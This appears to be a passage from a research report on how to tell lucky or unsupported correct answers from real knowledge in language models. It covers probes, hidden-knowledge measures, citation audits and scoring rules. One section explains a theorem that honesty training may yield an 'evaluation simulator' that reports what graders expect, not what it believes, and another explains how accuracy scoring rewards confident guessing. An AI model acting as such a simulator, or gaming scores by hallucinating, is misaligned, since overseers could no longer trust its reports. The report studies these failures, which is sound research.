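Outside artificial tasks, researchers seldom know everything that could have influenced an answer, but they can still check whether a particular text supports it. *EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked this for benchmarks in which a model reads a conversation with a person who may have depression and predicts their symptoms. The benchmarks grade each prediction against the person's score on a clinical scale or questionnaire. Even if the conversation gives no evidence about the person's sleep, a model can correctly predict that they have no sleep problems. It might be making an informed guess based on most people in the dataset sleeping well.

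Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens with what they call the unsupported-correct rate:

UCR = (U + D) / (N − R)

U is the number of correct predictions made without enough evidence in the conversation. D is the number of correct predictions made when the conversation supports the opposite conclusion. N is the total number of predictions, and R is the number for which the researchers couldn't classify the evidence.

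Three small commercial models each made 52 correct predictions out of 87, but 42 or 43 of the 52 lacked support, which is 48% or 49% of all 87. Requiring the models to quote the patient first didn't reduce this share. Letting them abstain when they judged the evidence insufficient cut it to between 21% and 40%, but they answered far fewer questions, and at least 69% of their remaining correct predictions were still unsupported.

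Other models had made most of the judgements about what counted as sufficient evidence, and they often failed when tested on conversations that the researchers had altered. Human annotators therefore relabelled 120 cases. With their labels, an average of 79% of correct predictions lacked support, compared with 82% before.

These percentages reflect the benchmarks more than the models. About 83% of the symptom questions lacked sufficient evidence in the conversation, so a program that guessed without reading the conversations could produce a similar proportion of unsupported correct answers. Xu and colleagues make no claim about how the models reached their predictions.

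Many deployed systems cite sources, which researchers can check. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presented SourceCheckup, a system that writes medical questions and checks whether the sources a model cites support its answers. According to the 2024 preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, GPT-4's judgements about the sources agreed with those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a later paper on health misinformation, notes that working links didn't ensure that the answers were fully supported. SourceCheckup tests only whether the cited source supports a statement, so a statement that fails could be a false claim about a drug or a true one with the wrong link.

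Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes an audit that checked both. The AI company Oumi collected 1,609 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, using factual questions with known answers. The results were:

- 39% gave the right answer and their sources supported every claim.
- 52% gave the right answer but included at least one claim that the sources didn't support.
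- 9% gave a wrong answer.

The 52% may include answers whose unsupported claim was only a side remark, so it doesn't measure how many answers were right by luck. The audit checked only the main answer for truth, so we don't know how many of the unsupported claims were false. The sources supported roughly two-thirds of the claims in summaries with a right answer and half of those in summaries with a wrong one, which suggests that support and truth are related but far from equivalent.

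After Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of right answers rose from 89% to 94% on 158 questions that Oumi could compare, but the share of summaries that were both right and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

Google objected that the test questions contain errors and don't resemble real searches, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The judges were also models, though Oumi checked a small sample by hand. Oumi also couldn't see everything Gemini had read. A claim without support in the cited passages might come from another part of the same page, a page Google didn't cite, or reliable training data.

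The newspaper report includes a case that resembles the two-worlds design. Google's summary gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. Of the three sources it cited, one gave no date, one was imprecise, and the third, a Wikipedia page, gave both years. If the summary had given 1986 and cited the same pages, it would have been right, but those pages would have given the model no better reason to choose 1986 than 1987.

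## Measurements inside the model

The evidence so far, which includes repeated answers, bets and cited sources, consists of outputs. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record the activations that produce an answer, which could change the verdict on case B. If the activations already marked 1931 as the right year, the one correct answer in twenty may have come from something the model had learned.

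### How a probe works

To train a probe for correctness, a researcher collects questions with right and wrong answers and runs each question through the model together with one of the answers. The researcher records the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, and fits a formula such as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w holds a weight for each of them, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. Fitting changes only w and b, not the model. The researcher then tests the formula on new questions.

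In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. A probe's score was the probability that it rated a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97.

A probe's good score shows that the activations carry the information, but the model's answers may not depend on it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with answers in six base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, and in their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged whether statements such as "Riga is not in Estonia" were true. Probes could distinguish true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models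 didn't use this information in their answers. Post-training fixed those answers.

A probe may also detect something in the text that the model never worked out. In Laubrock's other task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes distinguished human texts from AI texts well, but so did simple counts of word sequences. The models' answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

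Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing its activations and seeing how the output changes. Cho and colleagues used steering, which adds a multiple of the direction w to the activations while the model writes. Qwen2-7B got 61% of new questions wrong when steered towards "incorrect" and 52% when steered towards "correct". Steering along random directions had almost no effect. The model's answers therefore depend on w to some extent, although most of its errors remained.

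Cho and colleagues also erased the direction from the recorded activations, and the probes' accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the direction is necessary for detecting correctness. The test shows only that the probes need the direction, because it didn't measure whether the model's answers got worse.

### Information that is contained, used or available

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, separates three relations that a model can have to a piece of information:

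- The model contains it if someone examining the internal states could in principle recover it.
- The model uses it if it shapes which conclusions the model reaches, and which ones it keeps when someone challenges them.
- It is available for self-assessment if it shapes the model's judgements about whether its conclusions are justified.

Measurements inside a model can give different results from asking the model directly. Agolli cites an experiment in which a probe separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. Another study found that the probability a model gave to its answer predicted whether it would give way to contrary advice. The model changed its answer easily until that probability reached a certain level, where it abruptly became resistant.

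Information in a model counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Agolli says that a belief should serve as an unconditional premise in further reasoning and should guide action, whereas someone with a working hypothesis draws out its consequences only to decide what to check next. The last of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions is similar. Containing the information isn't enough, since a model can contain information about whether a negated statement is true and still give answers that don't reflect it. But requiring that the information be available for self-assessment would be too strict. Sosa's examinee at the eye test relies on a real ability that he can't vouch for, and a person can believe something without being able to say whether the belief is justified.

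A model's remark that it is "only guessing" is therefore based on the information available for self-assessment, which may be less than the information behind the answer. Agolli gives an invented example in which a reliable critic has warned an agent about each of 1,000 conclusions, only 100 of which rest on sound reasoning. An internal signal is present for 95 of those 100 and for 45 of the other 900, and the agent keeps only the conclusions with the signal. Of the 140 it keeps, 68% are sound, compared with 10% of the full 1,000. If its self-assessment can use only the critic's record and not the signal, the agent will judge all 140 unjustified, but it would still do worse by dropping them.

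Agolli doesn't claim that any current model works this way. The existing studies measure whether answers are correct, and no one has yet found a signal that tracks whether the reasoning was sound. Agolli proposes a two-part test. Changing the signal should alter which conclusions the model keeps but not its self-assessment, and changing the critic's record should do the reverse.

### Hidden knowledge

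Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much more factual information models contain than they express. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question q and a scoring method S,

K_q = (number of correct–incorrect pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (number of such pairs)

K is the average of K_q over all wordings of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order for every wording, and 0 otherwise.

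Suppose a researcher considers five possible answers to the question about the botanist's birth year. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | No | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1931 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1934 | No | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 1937 | No | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| in 1931 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. By generation probability, "1931" ranks above 1934 and 1937 but below 1928, and "in 1931" ranks below all three, so K_q is 2/6, or 0.33. The probe ranks both correct answers above every incorrect one, so its K_q is 1. The model in this example therefore has hidden knowledge of the year. If generation probability ranked 4 of the 6 pairs correctly for a second wording of the question, its K, the average over the two wordings, would be 0.5.

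Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it relies only on the model's output probabilities. They used three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal score came from a probe, and they say a model has hidden knowledge when this score gives a higher average K than the best external one. In Agolli's terms, the probe measures what the model contains, the generation probability reflects what it uses in answering, and the "True" score roughly indicates what is available when it assesses an answer.

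The study tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author, because these are hard to guess and have one right answer. For each question, the researchers generated the model's most probable answer and sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1. For 64% of questions, the correct answer didn't come up, so they added it. Another model marked all the answers. The researchers trained the probe on other people, products and books so it couldn't learn the test facts itself. To save resources, they used only one wording of each question.

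The probe gave a higher K than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, with gaps of 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller test of the larger Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5%.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong one. One question asked which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". When asked to check answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and the incorrect "BMW Group" the same score, 0.98. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

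Some of these cases could be luck. A random score would rank the correct answer above 20 different wrong answers about 5% of the time. These cases made up about 16% of the questions with no correct sample, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation. The correct answer also came from a database, while the model generated the wrong ones, so a probe that favoured the names of real companies and authors would tend to rank the correct answer highly.

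A perfect K doesn't show that a model believes the answer. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" at 0.465 and "Volvo" at 0.080, which was enough for a perfect K because the wrong answers scored lower. This resembles a best guess in Holguín's sense, which can be rational at very low confidence. K also doesn't measure where the information came from, so the model in case D could have a K of 1 for the botanist's birth year.

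The study also gives a reason not to treat every correct sample as knowledge. At least one sample was correct for 44% of questions, but choosing the sample with the highest probe score gave the right answer for only 24%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the models may have guessed some of the correct answers that the probe did not select. For case B, a researcher could check whether the probe ranks 1931 above the dozen other years. If it does, the model is more like Radford's examinee, who had learned the date but took his answer for a guess. If it doesn't, the model probably produced the correct answer by chance.

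### What a correctness probe detects

Labels for training a probe usually record what is true in the world, which can differ from what the model believes. On TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues' probe-based measure for Qwen2-7B scored 0.93, while asking the model whether an answer was true scored 0.48. They explain that the model confidently asserts misconceptions, so its output reflects what it believes rather than what is correct. But if the model believes a misconception, a probe that marks the misconception as wrong isn't measuring that belief. The model may contain conflicting information that it doesn't use, or the probe may have learned what misconceptions typically look like.

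The probes' scores on other data partly support the second explanation. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets. On a fourth they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rate wrong answers above right ones. A probe trained on that fourth set scored 0.99 there, using a direction almost perpendicular to the one learned from TruthfulQA. Training on several datasets at once raised the scores on new ones to between 0.73 and 0.91 in models with at least a billion parameters. Part of the signal may therefore be common to different subjects, as Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition requires, but a probe trained on a single dataset won't reliably find it. The probes also lost their advantage over asking the model on ordinary questions, where the two methods scored within about three points of each other.

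To check that the probe wasn't responding to style, the researchers wrote each answer in five forms, such as "The answer is: …" and "Simply put, …". Whether an answer was correct accounted for about 17 times as much variation as which form it took. A probe trained on the original answers scored 0.926 on answers to other questions written in the new forms, so it doesn't depend on the opening words. But every form contains the original answer unchanged, so this control doesn't test the effect of rewording the answer itself, and the probe could still be detecting how plausible an answer sounds.

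### True, false and neither

A probe with only two labels has to call every statement true or false, even if the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore added a third. On their definition, a statement is

- true for the model if its internal knowledge gives the statement at least a certain level of support,
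- false if it gives the denial at least a certain level of support, and
- neither if both fall short.

They tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, each labelled true, false or neither. For the "neither" statements they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", because no model could have learned anything about them. Their method examines every token in a statement, since the last one may not carry the signal. It trains a separate probe for each label, then combines the probes' scores.

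Ordinary two-way probes often labelled invented statements true or false with confidence. A three-way probe sorted the statements much better and worked better on subjects it hadn't been trained on. The directions for true and false were largely independent rather than opposite.

The researchers also steered the models just before the last part of a statement, for example after "The city of Riga is in". They compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random ending of the same length. The standardised difference was 0.44 for the new probe's "true" direction and 0.16 for a simple two-way probe. Although there is good evidence that models contain the third signal, "neither", there is no evidence that they use it, because the researchers didn't steer along that direction.

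The label "neither" fits local non-belief well when the names are invented, since a model has no reason to place Staakess anywhere. But the probe may instead have learned to recognise unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements are stand-ins that need further checking. A better test would include statements such as "Shakespeare's favourite colour was green", which combine a famous name with a fact that nobody recorded.

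The definition also groups together states that this report separates. If the threshold is 0.9, "neither" includes both a model with a credence of 0.6 in 1931, which has a reasonable best guess, and a model that has weighed conflicting records and suspended judgement.

In case B the definition can even give the wrong label. Suppose the model's support is spread evenly over 1931 and the dozen other years it named. Each year has a probability of about 0.08, so the denial of each has about 0.92. With a threshold of 0.9, the definition labels "She was born in 1931" as false for the model, along with the same statement about each of the other years. None of the 13 statements is labelled "neither", even though the model has no view about which year is right. A researcher looking for non-belief would have to test all the likely answers together.

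### Telling recall from guessing

Another approach is to look for differences in how a model produces recalled and guessed answers. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model completing "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where she was born, or it may have guessed from her Swedish-sounding name. If it relied on the name alone, it would have given the same answer even if she had been born in Denmark.

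They sorted the completions of three older models, GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2, into groups:

- Guesswork: the answer was of the right type, such as a city, but wasn't among the model's top three predictions for at least five rewordings.
- Heuristics: the answer was stable, but the person was invented, so the model could only have used a cue such as the name.
- Exact recall: the answer was stable and correct, showed no sign of such a cue, and concerned someone whose Wikipedia page had enough views for the model to have probably learned the fact.

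They then used causal tracing, which scrambles the model's representation of the person's name, restores the original activations at one place at a time, and measures how much of the answer's probability comes back. The middle layers were important for exact recall, while late layers at the last token were critical for guesses and heuristics.

This is evidence that recall and guessing work differently inside a model, but it doesn't yet provide a way to tell which one produced a particular answer. The patterns are averages over many examples, and ordinary story-like text also depended on the middle layers. The sorting relied on rewording and page views, so any mistakes in those tests carry over to the comparison. Earlier research often skipped the sorting and treated correct answers as recalled. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 such answers from a widely used dataset and found that 510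 probably relied on heuristics and 365 were about subjects probably too obscure for the model to have memorised.

Simpler methods have the same weakness. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) asked six frontier models questions about a collection of documents without showing them the documents, and told them to guess if necessary. It sorted the correct answers into yes-or-no questions, choices between two options, and everything else, which it labelled "memorization". The models got more than half of the two-way questions right, so they knew some of the answers. But the "memorization" label covers every correct name, date or number, including lucky and informed guesses, so it would also cover a correct "1931" in case B.

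Even a perfect test for recall wouldn't distinguish case D from case A. In both cases, the model recalls a year it read, and its activations need not show that one of the texts was about the wrong woman.

### Tracing an answer to its source

Evidence about the training data could separate those two cases. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) trained several small and medium-sized models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia text and counted how often particular facts appeared there. It also saved copies of the models during training so that researchers could see when each one began to answer a question correctly.

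Someone could search a corpus like this for every passage about the botanist. If the only source for 1931 was the article about her namesake, that would strongly suggest case D. But finding a matching passage doesn't prove that the answer came from it. *From Data to Knowledge* points out that a model can work out an answer from other facts or make an educated guess, and that it may answer correctly at one stage of training and wrongly later.

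Retraining the model on a changed article would be a stronger test. In case D the answer should change with the article, whereas in case A it should change only if the reliable texts do. The researcher would need several training runs for each version of the data, because if a fact appears only once in the data, a model might learn it in some runs and miss it in others.

This would identify the source but not show whether it was reliable. Someone would still have to compare the article with a parish register or another good record to discover that it had the wrong woman. The test is realistic for small models trained on public text, but for most commercial models, outsiders can't search the training data or repeat the training.

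### What training for honesty can't guarantee

If researchers can't reliably read a model's beliefs from its activations, they could try to train it to report them. This problem is called eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means the people asking can't observe the answer themselves. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what such training can guarantee.

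On one definition, an honest answer is the one the model considers most probable, and a truthful answer is one that is true. An honest answer can therefore be a guess. For example, if the model gives 1931 a credence of 0.1 and every other year less, "1931" is the honest answer.

The proof relies on idealised assumptions. The model has a definite set of beliefs about its environment, covering the same variables that the developers ask about. It isn't mistaken about what it observes. It is also "robustly capable", meaning it chooses the best available policy for its goal even when conditions change. The developers can reward only what they can check, so they reward answers that match an evaluator's best guess.

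Suppose the evaluator grades birth years using a reference book that is correct for every person in the training questions. An honest model that reports the most probable year and a model that predicts the year printed in the book will earn the same reward in training. Friedl and colleagues call the second model an evaluation simulator. If the book has a misprint for someone outside the training questions, and both models have read the parish register, the honest model will give the year in the register and the simulator will give the misprint.

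The main theorem generalises this example. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favour any one of the models that perform equally well, the method may produce the simulator. A second theorem covers an evaluator that makes mistakes during training. If a model can learn to predict those mistakes, being honest lowers its reward, so every robustly capable model will be a simulator.

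The main theorem shows that good feedback can't rule out a dishonest model, not that training will produce one. It doesn't cover methods that favour honest models for some other reason, perhaps their simplicity, or methods that inspect a model's activations as well as its behaviour.

Laubrock gives an example of correct feedback failing to carry over to another kind of text. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about who wrote news texts improved a model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries. But it reversed the model's answers on chat messages, so the model tended to attribute human messages to AI and AI messages to humans.

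Probes can have this problem too, because people also supply their labels. One probe might learn which statements people would label true and another which statements the model believes, and the two can agree on every training example. They would differ where the model's belief conflicts with the label, whether the model or the label is wrong. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad make the related criticism that earlier probing studies treated labels based on human knowledge as if they described what the model had learned.

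## Scoring and calibration when some correct answers are guesses

Most people who compare language models can't inspect the weights or the training data. They have a set of answers and an answer key, as examiners have had since the first multiple-choice test in 1914. Examiners have long known that some correct answers are guesses, and have developed several ways to allow for guessing.

### What examiners do about guessing

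Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A student knows 60 of the answers and picks at random on the other 40. About ten of those picks will be right, so the student gets 70. The traditional correction for guessing is

corrected score = R − W / (k − 1)

where R is the number of right answers, W is the number of wrong ones and k is the number of options. With four options, each lucky guess comes with three unlucky ones on average. The student's 30 wrong answers therefore suggest ten lucky guesses, and the corrected score is 60. One in seven of the 70 correct answers was a guess, but the calculation doesn't show which ones.

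The corrected score is only an estimate. The student could easily have guessed 7 or 13 answers correctly instead of 10, which would have made the corrected score 56 or 64.

The formula also assumes that people either know an answer or pick at random. If the student can rule out two options on each of the 40 questions, about 20 guesses will be right. The raw score is then 80 and the corrected score is about 73, so about 13 of the guesses still count as knowledge. False beliefs make the corrected score too low. A student who knows 60 answers, is firmly wrong about 20 and guesses the remaining 20 will get a corrected score of about 53.

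Language models often make informed guesses. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) note that models can beat chance on some tests when they are given only the answer options. The effect is largest on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct options and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the style reveals which option is correct.

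Item response theory, which test designers use to analyse exam questions, estimates the effect of guessing separately for each question. In a common version,

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The guessing parameter, c, is the chance that a very weak test-taker gets the question right. If c is 0.25 and the σ term is 0.6, the probability of a correct answer is 0.70, which matches the student's raw score.

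Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted a similar formula to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. They note that c can be lower than chance if models tend to choose a particular wrong option. Their main aim was to find mistakes in the answer keys, and 95% of the 200 questions their method ranked most suspicious were mislabelled. If the key is wrong, a guess can earn a point by matching it, while a model that knows the answer loses one.

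We can use item response theory to estimate the probability that a correct answer was a guess. If we treat the σ term as the probability that a model knows the answer, a weak model with a value of 0.05 will be right 29% of the time, and 83% of its correct answers will be guesses. For a strong model with a value of 0.95, about 1% of correct answers will be guesses. Even so, a particular correct answer from the weak model might be one of the few it knows.

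In 1965 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed asking test-takers to give a probability for every option. In the quadratic version of this method, the examiner adds up the squared differences between those probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The penalties for a question with four options include:

- 0.75 for someone who has no idea and gives each option 0.25
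- 0.50 for someone who has correctly ruled out two options and gives the others 0.5 each
- 0 for someone who is certain and right
- 2 for someone who is certain and wrong.

This is a proper scoring rule, so people get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually hold. Unlike the correction for guessing, it gives partial credit for partial knowledge. It also provides a probability for each answer, but only in the test-taker's own opinion. If 40 answers each have a probability of 0.25, about ten will be right, and the method doesn't distinguish half-remembered facts from random picks.

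Balepur and colleagues recommend probability scoring and penalties for wrong answers when testing language models. Examiners rarely use these methods on people, partly because they can be stressful, but the researchers don't see stress as a reason to avoid them with models.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

An accuracy score gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, because some answer always has at least a small chance of being right. A model that guesses 1,000 people's birthdays at random will get about three points, but it would get none by saying "I don't know" each time. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that on multiple-choice tests even a random guess scores better on average than declining.

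Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They asked the questions without further instructions, then asked them again after telling the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure.

| Model | Instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
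|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without instructions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made more than three times as many errors. Subtracting a tenth of a point for each error would have put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate.

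The GPT-5-mini results also give a rough idea of how many correct answers come from guessing. The instruction to guess added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so about 9% of the additional answers were right. The additional right answers made up about a quarter of the model's correct answers in the second test. These are net changes, since the model may have changed some of its original answers. Some of the additional right answers may have come from facts the model had learned but wasn't sure of, like the letters that Sosa's examinee reads correctly while thinking he is guessing.

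Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the other, WildBench, a model grades replies from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 5 or 6 for a reply with factual errors but only 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so admitting ignorance could score lower than making something up.

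The review shows that benchmarks reward guessing, but not that this is why models guess. *KARL* (2026) provides more direct evidence, because it trained models on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Accuracy rose, including on other sets of questions, but the models completely stopped abstaining. But developers don't have to train models this way, and GPT-5-mini's high abstention rate shows that they sometimes accept a lower accuracy score.

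### When a guess should pay

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs L points and abstaining earns 0, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). An examiner who wants models to answer only when they are more than t confident should therefore set the penalty at

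L = t / (1 − t)

With this penalty, the expected score simplifies to (p − t) / (1 − t), which is positive when p is greater than t and negative when it is less. The table shows what happens when an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Confidence needed to answer (t) | Penalty for an error (L) | Expected score if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 |
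| 0.80 | 4 | −1.00 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −3.00 |

The first row is the traditional correction for guessing on a test with four options. It makes a random guess worth nothing on average, but still rewards anyone who can rule out even one option.

Penalties of this kind are old, and several university entrance exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and they call this an open rubric. They tested the idea by having four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed.

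Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this check lowered every model's score. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, although its average score would have risen from 0.02 to 0.21 with a penalty of 1 point per error. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty from 0 to 9. With no penalty, the check meant choosing the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

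One objection to stating the penalty is that people who use chatbots rarely say how confident they want an answer to be. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests with no stated penalty are closer to everyday use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) used such a test for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deducted 4 points for each error without telling the systems, to measure how they behave as sold. But a system can then lose points simply because its developer had a different threshold in mind. An unstated penalty shows what a model does by default, but testing whether it can adjust to the stakes requires stating the penalty.

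A penalty also can't make a model's confidence accurate. Without the consistency check, all four models had negative average scores when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question. This happened even though the questions included the penalty. Wang and colleagues also found that models tended to answer regardless of the penalty. The scoring rule reveals this weakness, which accuracy scores hide, so these results don't count against the rule.

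Declining too often is also a problem. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. The threshold rule discourages this too, because when t is 0.75, a model that is 95% confident gives up an expected 0.8 points by declining. But penalties may work less well in training than in testing. *KARL* reports that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for correct answers, abstentions and errors did not teach models when to abstain.

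The most important limitation for this report is that a lucky guess still earns a full point, even when penalties make guessing lose points on average. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gives no credit for lucky guesses in one of its tests. Small models answer questions from a passage that contains a planted false name, and they should decline because the passage is unreliable. Any answer counts as a failure, even if it matches the key. This rule also denies credit to a model that ignored the passage and recalled the right answer from its training, so the paper reports these correct answers separately.

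### Calibration without knowledge

A model can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything. If it guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence, it will be right 25% of the time, which matches its reported confidence.

The Brier score is a common measure of how good such predictions are. It is the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. For this model it is

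0.25 × (1 − 0.25)² + 0.75 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875

Like the student, each of three models knows 60 answers and guesses at random on 40 others.

| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses everything and reports 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| Knows 60 and always reports 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Knows 60 and always reports 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
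| Knows 60, reports 100% for those and 25% for guesses | 70% | 0 | 0.075 | 0.625 |

The model that knows nothing has a better Brier score than two of the models that know 60 answers. This is because the score only measures how well a model predicts whether it will be right, and it is fairly easy to predict that a random guess will probably be wrong.

The model that always reports 70% confidence is also perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't indicate which answers it knows. Only the last model's confidence distinguishes known answers from guesses, and neither its accuracy nor its calibration error reflects this.

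The final column combines both things that matter, and researchers have used it to train a model. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave a reward of 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the model's stated confidence. This equals 1 or 0 for the answer minus its squared error. If the answer's real chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

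q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

This is highest when p equals q, so the rule is proper. The reward is then q², so a model also gains from choosing an answer that is more likely to be right.

Training with this reward made the model much better at reporting its confidence, cutting its calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. Its accuracy barely changed, rising from 34.5% to 35.8%.

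Lowering every confidence to about 36% would explain only part of the improvement, because it would have produced a Brier score of 0.23. The trained model must also have given its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. Guo and colleagues think training brought out a signal the model already contained, which would fit the evidence from probes that models often contain information their answers don't express.

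Calibration error can also be misleading for a model that never guesses. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a model always reports 0% confidence, its calibration error is the worst possible if every answer is right and zero if every answer is wrong.

A confident lucky answer shows the same problem in a single case. If the model in case B answers 1931 with 99% confidence, its squared error on that answer is only 0.0001. Across 20 repeats at the same confidence, with one correct answer, its average squared error is 0.93, which is very poor. The scoring rule reveals the guessing only because the examiner also sees the other 19 answers.

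In case D, more repeats don't help, because the model would give the same confident answer and score well almost every time. To lower the model's overall score, the examiner would need to ask about other people whom articles have confused with a namesake. Even a poor average on those questions wouldn't change the excellent score on this one.

### How current benchmarks treat errors and guesses

Some benchmarks now penalise errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual recall for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It reports three figures:

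- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it ranges from −100 to 100. Declining neither gains nor loses points.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or only partly answered.

The net score uses a penalty of 1, so a guess pays when it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

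At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. A penalty can change a ranking substantially. In one set of 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but its net score was 20, compared with 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. These rates imply that its shares of right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so its net score stayed the same. This would happen if the newer model had answered a few extra questions with a 50% chance of being right on each.

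Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong, and its hallucination rate was about 57%. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

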